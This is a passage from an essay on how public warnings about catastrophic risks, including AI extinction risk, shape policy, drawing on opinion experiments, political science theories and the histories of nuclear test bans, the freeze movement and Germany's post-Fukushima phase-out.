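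Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to produce the larger change because they divide people less along political lines. In the science funding experiment, support rose mainly among people who had known little about the subject and hardly changed among those who knew more. So whether a danger feels personal is not enough to predict what people will want done about it. AI may have been more like satellites than science funding when few people had an opinion on it, but that is less likely by late 2026, with politicians campaigning on it.

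### An hour of argument about extinction

A speaker with an hour can give more reasons than a headline can, and can also answer questions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin co-wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was measuring how well he had persuaded people.

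The audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80% and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and six chose a lower one.

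Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This resembles the pattern in the science funding experiment, but it is only suggestive because the groups are so small. The experts may have heard the arguments before, or may have found the counterarguments more convincing than other people did.

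The comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people who attended. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high number. Before the talk began, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so agreement had almost no room to rise.

### Losing faith in safety tests

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied people who had not chosen to hear about AI. Most of their 815 American participants read neutral articles about AI. Half of these articles used words that suggest a mind, such as "think", and half did not. The wording had little or no effect on readers' opinions. This counts slightly against the vividness claim, since only the language changed, but neither version was meant to frighten anyone.

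Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers included this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Afterwards, these readers took a worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that safety tests could prevent harm. It was unclear whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI.

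The result for society is the firmer of the two, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety tests changed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so the later ones may have drawn gloomier answers whatever people had read. Hou and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the results with those of people who read neutral articles and answered the same questions, but they report only the change within the group that read the frightening articles.

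If the loss of confidence is real, it matters more for policy than a general dislike of AI, because many flexible policies depend on tests. A government might license an AI system that passes them, or lift a pause once good tests exist. People who no longer believe in tests have less reason to accept such policies and might prefer a ban. They might instead conclude that nothing will work and stop paying attention, as Witte's model would predict. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, so their results cannot show which reaction is more common.

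### Liking a policy and accepting it

Most of the AI experiments measured how worried people were, and Trippenbach's test measured what people said would make them act. The climate and satellite experiments measured support for policies, but usually only its degree, such as how much spending people wanted, how high a priority they gave the issue, or how strongly they approved of a tax. None of these studies reports whether frightening people changed their choice between an absolute policy and a flexible one.

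Asking people to rate each policy separately would not be enough to show whether a warning gives policymakers more room to manoeuvre. Suppose the average voter rates licences for AI companies 5 out of 7 and a ban on advanced AI 3 out of 7 before a warning, then 6 and 5 after it. Support for both has risen, so a minister who favours licences may think she has more room to manoeuvre, but licences now lead the ban by 1 point instead of 2.

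She does if voters see the licence as a useful step. But some may now see it as a way to let the companies carry on. They might rate it 6 because it is better than nothing, and still vote against a minister who stopped there. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask people whether they would still support a politician who delivered the licence and refused the ban. Adding that question to an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's would cost very little.

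## How public opinion limits or frees policymakers

A minister willing to accept licensing instead of a ban has to guess whether supporters who want the ban will still back her. The political scientist Robert Putnam built a theory of international negotiation around this kind of guess.

### Playing at two tables

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) compares a leader in international talks to someone playing a game at two tables. She faces foreign governments at one table and, at the other, the legislators, parties and interest groups whose support she needs at home. A sensible move at one table can ruin her at the other. People at home must then ratify whatever she agrees abroad, though not always by a formal vote. Trade unions, for example, can in effect reject an austerity programme their government has negotiated by refusing to cooperate with it.

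A negotiator's *win-set*, in Putnam's term, is the set of all agreements that her domestic supporters would accept. They compare each agreement only with having no agreement. Two governments can therefore agree only on something that lies in both win-sets. In the long talks over the Falkland Islands before the 1982 war, one side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam thought war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the British and Argentine win-sets did not overlap.

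Suppose policy on a dangerous technology is measured from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban), and current policy is at 2. A legislature whose ideal is 4 will accept any policy at least as close to 4 as the current one, which means anything from 2 to 6. If public alarm moves its ideal to 6, current policy is four points away, so the legislature will accept anything from 2 to 10. The alarm has doubled the range of acceptable policies without ruling out any partial measure.

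A foreign government that will accept only 2 to 5 could reach a deal with the legislature either before or after the alarm. If it insisted on 7 to 9 instead, it could reach a deal only after the alarm.

But if voters at home will accept only 9 or more and the partner will accept only 2 to 5, no agreement is acceptable to both. Policy stays at 2, so the people who wanted a ban get the weakest policy that was considered.

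Strong concern alone cannot explain this result. A legislature whose ideal was 10 would still prefer 5 to 2, because 5 is closer to 10. Voters who turn down 5 and keep 2 must have another reason. They may believe that half measures do nothing, so 5 is no safer than 2. They may expect a partial deal to reduce the pressure for a ban, or they may refuse on principle to license something that could kill everyone. A warning can make people much more frightened without giving them any of these reasons, and it can also persuade people that nothing short of a ban is worth having without making them more frightened.

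Voters who are a little stubborn can help their negotiator. If they would reject a weak deal, the foreign government has to concede more than it might otherwise have done to get an agreement. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. But if voters demand more than the other side will concede, no deal is possible. Negotiators often misjudge this limit because, as Putnam found, they tend to know little about each other's domestic politics.

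A public split between opposed camps can also leave a government more options than a united one. Suppose 45% of voters want inspections but prefer doing nothing to a ban, another 45% want a ban but prefer doing nothing to inspections, and the remaining 10% prefer the ban but would take either over doing nothing. Inspections and a ban would each beat doing nothing by 55% to 45%. If 90% of voters belonged to the camp that wants inspections and the other 10% were as before, only inspections could pass. In the divided country, however, both options depend on the small group in the middle, and neither would get the two-thirds majority that the US Senate requires for a treaty.

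It is hard to predict whether public warnings will enlarge or shrink a negotiator's win-set, the range of agreements that would win approval at home. People who think they would lose a lot without an agreement will accept more kinds of agreement, so fear of a catastrophe should enlarge the win-set. But Putnam observed that publicity often draws in groups that worry less about the talks failing, which shrinks it, and he thought this was one reason most diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally the public behind the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate rejected it.

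### Demand that falls when government acts

Most polls do not ask people where on such a scale they would like policy to be. They ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now. In Wlezien (1995), *The Public as Thermostat*, the answer depends on two quantities:

R = P* − P

The public's demand for more policy (R) is the level it prefers (P*) minus the current level (P). The public therefore acts like a thermostat, which calls for heat while the room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. On a scale from 0 to 10, a public that prefers 6 when policy is at 2 has a demand of 4. If the government then moves policy to 5, demand falls to 1, even though nobody has become less worried. If the government goes on to 8, demand becomes −2 and people ask it to scale back.

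Wlezien tested this on American budgets from 1977 to 1991. Surveys had asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas, and he subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". Each 1% rise in defence appropriations, after inflation, lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points. Net support rose when more Americans disliked the Soviet Union. Fifteen years is a small sample, but the result held when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

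The effect was much weaker for social spending. A 1% rise in the total for five social programmes lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people mostly did not respond to changes in the programme they were asked about. Wlezien attributed this to there being less news about those budgets. Stuart Soroka, his later co-author, accepted in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* that many individuals are poorly informed, but said the public as a whole often responds sensibly when policy changes.

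The AP-NORC finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast roughly measures R, the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have. If opinion on AI works like a thermostat, with demand for regulation falling as regulation increases, that majority should shrink after Congress passes a law, even if people remain just as afraid. A campaign that wins a modest first step may therefore find it harder to win the next. This is less of a problem among people who want a total ban. If a ban is 10 and current policy is 2, their demand is 8. A reform that moves policy to 5 still leaves their demand at 5, which is more than the moderate public demanded before any reform.

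The timing of any fall in public demand also matters. In defence, the public reacted to the decision to appropriate money but did not react separately to the spending that followed. If people respond to safety laws the same way, a government could reduce demand for regulation by announcing a strict law that it barely enforces. An inspection regime is harder to follow than a defence budget, so people might equally fail to notice a good law and keep demanding one.

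The thermostatic model of public opinion may not fit every danger. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Coggins and colleagues, the model describes opinion on issues that divide the political parties, while opinion on non-partisan issues and on slow changes in social values follows other patterns. A new danger may start as one kind of issue and become another.

### The price of a public promise

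A leader can also restrict her own options by what she says. In a 1994 article on international crises, the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down suffers politically at home. He called this harm an *audience cost*, and argued that it gives the other country reason to believe the threat. One of his examples was President Kennedy's televised announcement of the blockade of Cuba in 1962.

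Public disapproval of leaders who back down from threats is hard to observe in history, because leaders who expect it will try not to back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore used survey experiments to compare a leader who made a threat and dropped it with one who never got involved. Respondents thought worse of the leader who had made the threat, and their disapproval was greater the further he had escalated before retreating.

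Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people in a threatened country expect the foreign leader to lose approval at home if he doesn't carry out his threat. In October 2025, 1,404 Americans read about an imaginary country that objected to a US military base in a neighbouring country. In one version, its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In another, he did nothing from the start. The Americans expected his approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and they expected almost the same drop whether he was a dictator or an elected leader. The threat also made them 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to expect an attack.

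Real crises give less support to the theory of audience costs than simulations do. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard criticised the theory's supporters for producing very little evidence from outside simulations. They found that people care about their country's reputation whether or not the leader has issued an explicit threat, and that authoritarian governments do not read democratic politics as the theory requires. Takei and colleagues mention historical evidence that Khrushchev gave little attention to Kennedy's position at home. The audience costs that did appear were mostly in cases where the public already favoured a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat.

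Little of this research concerns promises about dangerous technologies, but its logic applies to them too. A president who tells voters that she will never allow superintelligence may lose support if she signs a treaty that merely limits it. By the same reasoning, she would lose support for breaking a promise to leave the industry alone. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that a public that values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it. If Snyder and Borghard are right, however, breaking her promise on superintelligence would add only a little to voters' anger. Those who wanted a ban would be angry about the weaker treaty even if she had promised nothing, and those who never wanted one might forgive her.

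### Quiet issues and short openings

On many subjects the public puts no pressure on policymakers, but organised interests do. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and company managers usually got the ones they wanted. Managers understood the subject, legislators relied on what they said, and no politician could win an election by defying them. Managers did worse on subjects that voters followed closely, such as executive pay.

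Public alarm may give an official more room to regulate a powerful industry. The companies' objections could be enough to kill her proposal before the alarm, but afterwards politicians who side with the companies have something to lose. The alarm helps her less with the details of the law, because voters may notice whether the government acted without noticing how it defined a dangerous system or who pays the inspectors. The companies can keep much of their influence over those details.

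Public attention also tends to be brief. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington, describes three largely independent processes: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. Major change becomes possible when the three come together, which Kingdon called a *policy window*. A disaster or an election may open a window, but it soon closes, perhaps because people feel that the government has dealt with the problem or because their attention has moved to another issue.

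Specialists seldom have time to design a new policy while public alarm is high, so governments tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready. If the only finished draft is a ban, an alarmed legislature may pass the ban or pass nothing, even if most of its members would have voted for inspections. A poll of voters would not reveal this limit, because it comes from which proposals have been drafted.

### Emergencies and deadlines

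Some warnings claim that a danger threatens survival and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that if the audience accepts such a claim, the government can take measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, surveillance or rule by decree. They called this process *securitisation*, and regarded a claim that the audience does not accept as only an attempt at it.

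In this theory, an alarmed public gives the government more room to act and its critics less. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Only one senator voted against it. Several of the new powers were due to expire after four years, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006.

Buzan and his colleagues generally thought it better to return issues to normal politics, where people can argue about them. Campaigners have a more selfish reason for caution, because they cannot control which exceptional measures a frightened public will allow. The spy scare of 1946, for example, raised support for military control of atomic energy. Someone who calls AI an existential threat hoping for a ban might instead help bring about a secret government programme to build it first.

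The word "emergency" does not always have this effect, though. The British House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, but the next month Parliament tightened the country's 2050 emissions target through the procedure in its existing climate law rather than by decree.

Climate campaigners often set deadlines for action. After a UN scientific report in 2018 on limiting warming to 1.5°C, many said the world had 12 years left to act. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues criticised such claims in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). The harm from warming increases gradually, so 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C but better than 1.7°C, and cutting emissions is always worthwhile. A deadline instead suggests that the world will either succeed or fail. When the date arrives, some people may conclude that it is too late to act, and others that the scientists raised a false alarm.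 Politicians who believe time has run out may also turn to drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight back into space.

A deadline is useful because legislators can always find a reason to put off a difficult vote. Some dangers do have a real deadline, as the year 2000 computer problem did. But for most catastrophic risks, nobody knows the date or whether there is one, and a government that has promised to act by a particular year may struggle to justify continuing with a slower policy afterwards.

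### What officials say about catastrophe

Few researchers have asked policymakers how they regard catastrophic risks. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews, held from late 2019 into 2020, with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology. They included civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and campaign groups.

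Most thought that existing arrangements would fail in a crisis, and several said that governments act only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, one adviser recalled that the United States had rethought its domestic security only after 11 September, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

Interviewees mentioned fear of voters less often than lack of time and money. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing. Public health agencies struggled to get steady funding for emergencies that might not come. But voters did set one firm limit, according to a specialist in health security. If Britain or the United States made something the whole world needed in a crisis, its politicians would have to serve their own citizens first or face their fury. An international agreement to share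 vaccines may therefore fall outside the win-set (the range of agreements that would win approval at home) when countries need it.

The interviewees disagreed about whether to speak of catastrophe. One said that such talk "scares" senior leaders, who would think it too far out, and suggested saying "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another looked forward to being able to tell a four-star general that he worked on existential risk without being taken for a doomsday prepper.

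One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. The member did not much care about the subject. So experts worried about a danger can benefit from quiet politics, as companies do. Another interviewee said outsiders can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, which suggests this kind of influence may shrink when a danger becomes a public controversy.

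Nathan and Hyams conclude that the right language depends on the obstacle to reform. If officials neglect a danger because no single department is responsible for it, careful wording inside government may be enough. If the obstacle is military or economic competition, or short election cycles, reform probably needs wide public support, and blunt talk of catastrophe may help to build it.

The interview study does not claim that its 16 interviewees, found partly through personal contacts, represent policymakers in general. The interviews are also old by the standards of AI. By September 2026, a senator and a member of the House were proposing to ban superintelligence, so leaders are less likely to consider the subject too fringe.

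### Leaders who make the opinion they obey

All these theories treat public opinion as something leaders must take into account, but leaders also help to create it and may exaggerate how much it binds them. A negotiator, for example, has an incentive to say that she wants to agree but her voters would never accept it.

A leader's public position can be a misleading guide to what he is able to do. At the Bonn summit of 1978, other governments wanted West Germany to stimulate its economy. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt appeared reluctant to the end, then agreed to spend an extra 1% of national income. Putnam found that Schmidt had privately wanted the stimulus all along but could not easily have got it past his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank, so he let other governments push him into it.

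Wlezien's findings, however, suggest that the public does not simply follow its leaders. If it did, its support for further increases in defence spending would have grown each time spending rose, because governments that raise defence spending usually argue that the country needs it. Wlezien found that support fell instead. Takei and colleagues also cite recent research in which public opinion changed the preferences of members of the foreign policy elite.

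Leaders probably have more influence over the level of policy that people prefer, P* in Wlezien's equation. For defence, the preferred level moved with Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, and they learned most of what they knew about the country from officials and the press. A president could raise support for defence spending by making the Soviet threat look worse, though support for further increases would still fall once he had spent the money.

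Leaders who stir up public opinion cannot always calm it again. Putnam gives the example of a politician who talks about a "missile gap" to show foreign governments that the country stands behind him. This may strengthen his position in negotiations, but it can also permanently change his supporters' minds, and they may then reject the compromise he brings home.

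## Three cases of public alarm about nuclear dangers

In the 1950s people in many countries feared the fallout from nuclear tests. In the early 1980s they feared nuclear war, and in 2011 many Germans feared an accident like the one at Fukushima in Japan. Each time, many people wanted their governments to stop something altogether. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually responded to the fears of the 1950s and 1980s with treaties that gave campaigners only part of what they wanted. Germany gave its protesters nearly everything they wanted, and closed reactors that it had decided only months earlier to keep running.

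### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). A military analysis that May concluded that such a bomb would spread life-threatening fallout over about 5,000 square miles. Some of Bravo's fallout landed on a Japanese fishing crew, who did not recognise the ash, and contributed to the death of one of them.

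The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear testing, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, while its internal studies were raising questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. Scientists outside the government supplied many of the warnings. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, researchers asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth and found a marked increase in strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also reports radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959.

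Children's teeth made the warnings about fallout vivid to their parents, and the warnings were also broadly right. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. Spread over the whole population, that is a very small risk for each person. An official who told a mother that her child was almost certainly safe and a critic who told her that the tests would kill thousands could both have been telling the truth.

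Pauling's petition asked for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. India and several other countries had proposed the same after Bravo, according to EBSCO. This was an absolute policy on testing, though it would have let the nuclear powers keep the weapons they had.

President Eisenhower was interested in halting nuclear tests. In May 1954 he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to go on testing, and he was reluctant to overrule them. The pressure grew in March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The next month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the United States could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies if it took no steps on arms control. Scientific advisers also told Eisenhower that the country would soon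 be ahead in nearly every class of weapon, so a halt would do it little harm. In August he offered to stop for a year if the other nuclear powers did. The resulting moratorium began late in 1958 and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

Public opinion had helped to make a halt possible, but it also seemed to rule out a partial ban. In January 1959 John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground until the two sides had agreed how to detect them. Dulles, the secretary of state, told him that this was politically impossible because the United States would take all the blame when the talks failed if it stopped asking for a complete ban. But in April, with Dulles in hospital, Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union roughly what McCone had suggested. Dulles had therefore probably overestimated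 how much public opinion limited the government's choices.

The Soviet Union rejected the offer and held out for a complete ban. The main obstacle was that a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union about 20 times a year. They later came down to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system, so Kennedy might not have got a treaty ratified even if he had accepted Khrushchev's number.

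Secrecy made agreement harder. The US Air Force had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and therefore how many events inspectors would have to check. Its work was so highly classified that several years passed before anyone discovered the error. In 1953, Oppenheimer had blamed secrecy for this sort of mistake.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris left the country that carried them out, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to test in every environment, but they supported the treaty once the White House met their conditions on further testing. The Senate approved it by 80 votes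 to 19.

Fear of fallout was only one reason for the treaty. Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. He especially hoped to hinder China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both governments more eager to agree. But these were reasons for a complete ban at least as much as for a partial one, since a country can develop a bomb by testing underground. Fear of fallout better explains why a treaty that stopped only the tests that spread the most fallout was so popular.

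Public pressure for a complete ban fell once the tests went underground. The encyclopedia article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes this to the end of atmospheric tests, the most visible sign of the arms race. If people had mainly wanted clean milk, the government was now providing it, and their demand fell as Wlezien's thermostat model would predict. The historian Paul Boyer suggested other reasons in his 1984 essay *From Activism to Apathy*, including the Vietnam War, which gave activists something more urgent to oppose, though we can't know how the movement would have fared without it.

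The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Some American and Soviet underground tests released radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013), but neither government faced much public criticism. Supporters of a complete ban waited until 1996 for a treaty, and the US Senate rejected it three years later. The partial ban protected people's health and probably weakened the campaign against the arms race. But rejecting the partial ban might have gained campaigners nothing, because the two governments would still have disagreed about inspections.

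### The freeze movement and the treaty of 1987

Some of the alarm of the early 1980s came from statements by the American government. Members of the Reagan administration spoke of fighting and winning a nuclear war while they expanded the country's arsenal. NATO planned to put 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe from 1983, and opposition to the plan grew into a peace movement across the continent, according to the Wilson Center.

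In the United States the movement united behind a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher. Peace groups had been calling on their own country to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. According to the historian Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them in December 1979 that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. Her proposal, the nuclear freeze, would have halted the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons by both countries.

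Forsberg was right about the freeze's appeal. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, the country's largest political rally up to then. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it. On average, five polls in 1983 found 72% in favour and 20% opposed.

The freeze would have banned all new nuclear weapons, but it would have left each side with its existing arsenal and taken effect only once both governments agreed. People could support it as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons or as a way to preserve the balance between the two countries. We can therefore learn little from the polls about what else its supporters would have accepted.

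On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after adding a condition that reductions should follow within a reasonable time. Three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX, a large new nuclear missile. Some members voted for both, even though a freeze would have stopped the missile. They may have seen the resolution mainly as a way to tell Reagan to negotiate. It would not have forced him to, and the Senate defeated a similar resolution.

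Herman Kahn, who died that July, thought the freeze was bad policy. Kahn (1984), in *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, argued that nobody could reliably verify it and that it would preserve what he saw as the Soviet Union's military advantage. He also pointed out that new weapons can be safer than old ones. The missiles that replaced bombers in the 1960s were less vulnerable and less prone to accidents. A freeze in 1960 would have prevented the 75% fall since then in the total explosive power of the American stockpile, which happened largely because more accurate weapons did not need such big warheads.

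Kahn wanted governments to be able to increase, reduce or change their forces, whichever made the world safer. But a government with that freedom can also build weapons that make the world more dangerous, and many supporters of the freeze thought Reagan was doing so. Kahn thought leaders should reject a freeze, but he accepted that the call for one had been "an effective way of telling national leaders" to do something about public fears.

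Two more warnings followed late in 1983. The television film *The Day After* hardly changed viewers' opinions on arms control, but it may have had more effect on Reagan. He saw it in October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. So the film strengthened his wish to avoid war without making him doubt that he needed nuclear weapons.

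In December, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a paper in *Science* on what they called nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block so much sunlight that inland temperatures would fall well below freezing, even in summer. Kahn had written that no respectable analysis showed that nuclear war was likely to destroy all human life. He had mentioned a new Ice Age as an unlikely possibility and admitted that the data were too poor for certainty.

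In an article in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan used the warning of possible extinction to argue for limiting nuclear arsenals, not abolishing them. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and wanted the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals below that level so that even a war using every weapon would not cause one. This would have been a drastic cut, since by Kahn's count the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons.

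Sagan's limit depended on an uncertain calculation. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in the same magazine that the cooling would be much milder. The Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible and cited it in support of missile defences and the weapons it was already buying. Sagan and the Pentagon could both take the warning seriously and still favour very different policies.

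The White House treated the freeze as a threat to its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election. From the spring of 1982, an interdepartmental group worked to counter the movement's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it.

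Reagan also changed how he talked about nuclear weapons. In April 1982 he began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In March 1983 he proposed a defence against missiles, which let him offer his own promise of safety as an alternative to the freeze. That autumn he startled his secretary of state by suggesting that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

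The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles grew out of an earlier all-or-nothing offer. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes how, in 1981, West European leaders were pressing Reagan to negotiate and public protest had begun to affect the debate inside his administration. That November Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its comparable ones. Some officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, and NATO began to deploy the missiles in 1983 despite the protests. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, signalled at a 1986 summit with Reagan that he accepted the zero option, according to The Nation. The extreme offer had been popular but apparently useless for years, yet it was still available when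 a Soviet leader wanted a deal.

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Wittner gives much of it to the peace movement, and quotes Gorbachev as saying that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Gorbachev had good reason to flatter them, though he also met their leaders often. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, claimed in 1992 that the Reagan administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and succeeded through strength. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, replies that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), emphasises Reagan's own long-standing hatred of the weapons. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that historians of Reagan play down the political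 threat from the freeze movement, while its former members dominate the histories of the movement.

The timing suggests that no single factor produced the 1987 treaty. News coverage of the freeze movement fell sharply after 1983, and Reagan won a second term in 1984 without accepting a freeze, so the movement can hardly have forced him to sign a treaty three years later. Reagan's views and the American build-up both preceded the treaty by years, whereas Gorbachev came to power shortly before it. The movement probably had most effect between 1981 and 1983, when it made it politically damaging for Reagan to have no arms control policy. He then took public positions that he could still use after the pressure had gone. His reputation as a hawk also helped at home, where the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

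### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit Japan and led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant. *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) cites research which found that the accident received far more media coverage in Germany than elsewhere. An opinion piece from the German broadcaster DW describes incessant reports on the chances of fallout reaching Frankfurt, about 9,000 km away. Chancellor Angela Merkel gave a better reason for concern, which was that if a country as advanced as Japan could not fully control the risks of nuclear power, perhaps Germany couldn't either.

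About 250,000 people protested across Germany in the following weeks. On 27 March Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost six decades, and the anti-nuclear Greens doubled their share of the vote. *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat* (Baetz, 2011) reported that the election had in effect been a referendum on nuclear power.

In December 2010, Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by 12 years on average, according to the student thesis *Atomkraft Nein Danke*. Three days after the earthquake, Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and she then took the oldest reactors off the grid.

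A three-month suspension is a flexible measure, but many voters did not trust it. The economy minister had privately told business leaders that it was a political ploy, and somebody leaked the minutes to a newspaper (PRI, 2011). People who believed him could expect the government to switch the reactors back on after the election. Merkel would have found it hard to persuade them with any measure she could easily undo.

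An ethics commission advised the government that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. In August 2011 a new law cancelled the extension and closed eight reactors for good, according to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste. The other nine had to close by fixed dates, the last in 2022. The law passed with a large majority and, according to the thesis, had no provision for a later review.

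Ten years later, the energy minister, Robert Habeck of the Greens, said the phase-out was "agreed, set out clearly in statute" and "now happening" in his ministry's statement *Nuclear phase-out makes our country safer* (BMWK, 2021). Two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Germany soon lost most of its Russian gas. Germany still had three working reactors, but the government kept them open for only three and a half months beyond their deadline, until 15 April 2023 (BASE, *Operating times*).

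Parliament could have changed the law again, but the Greens were in the governing coalition and the reactors' owners had spent a decade preparing to close them. Public opinion had shifted by April 2023, when polls found more Germans against the closure than for it, but by then keeping the reactors open would have been difficult.

The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what the phase-out cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly data on German power plants to train a model that predicted how much electricity each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. The phase-out lowered nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year between 2011 and 2017. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and most of the rest came from gas and imports.

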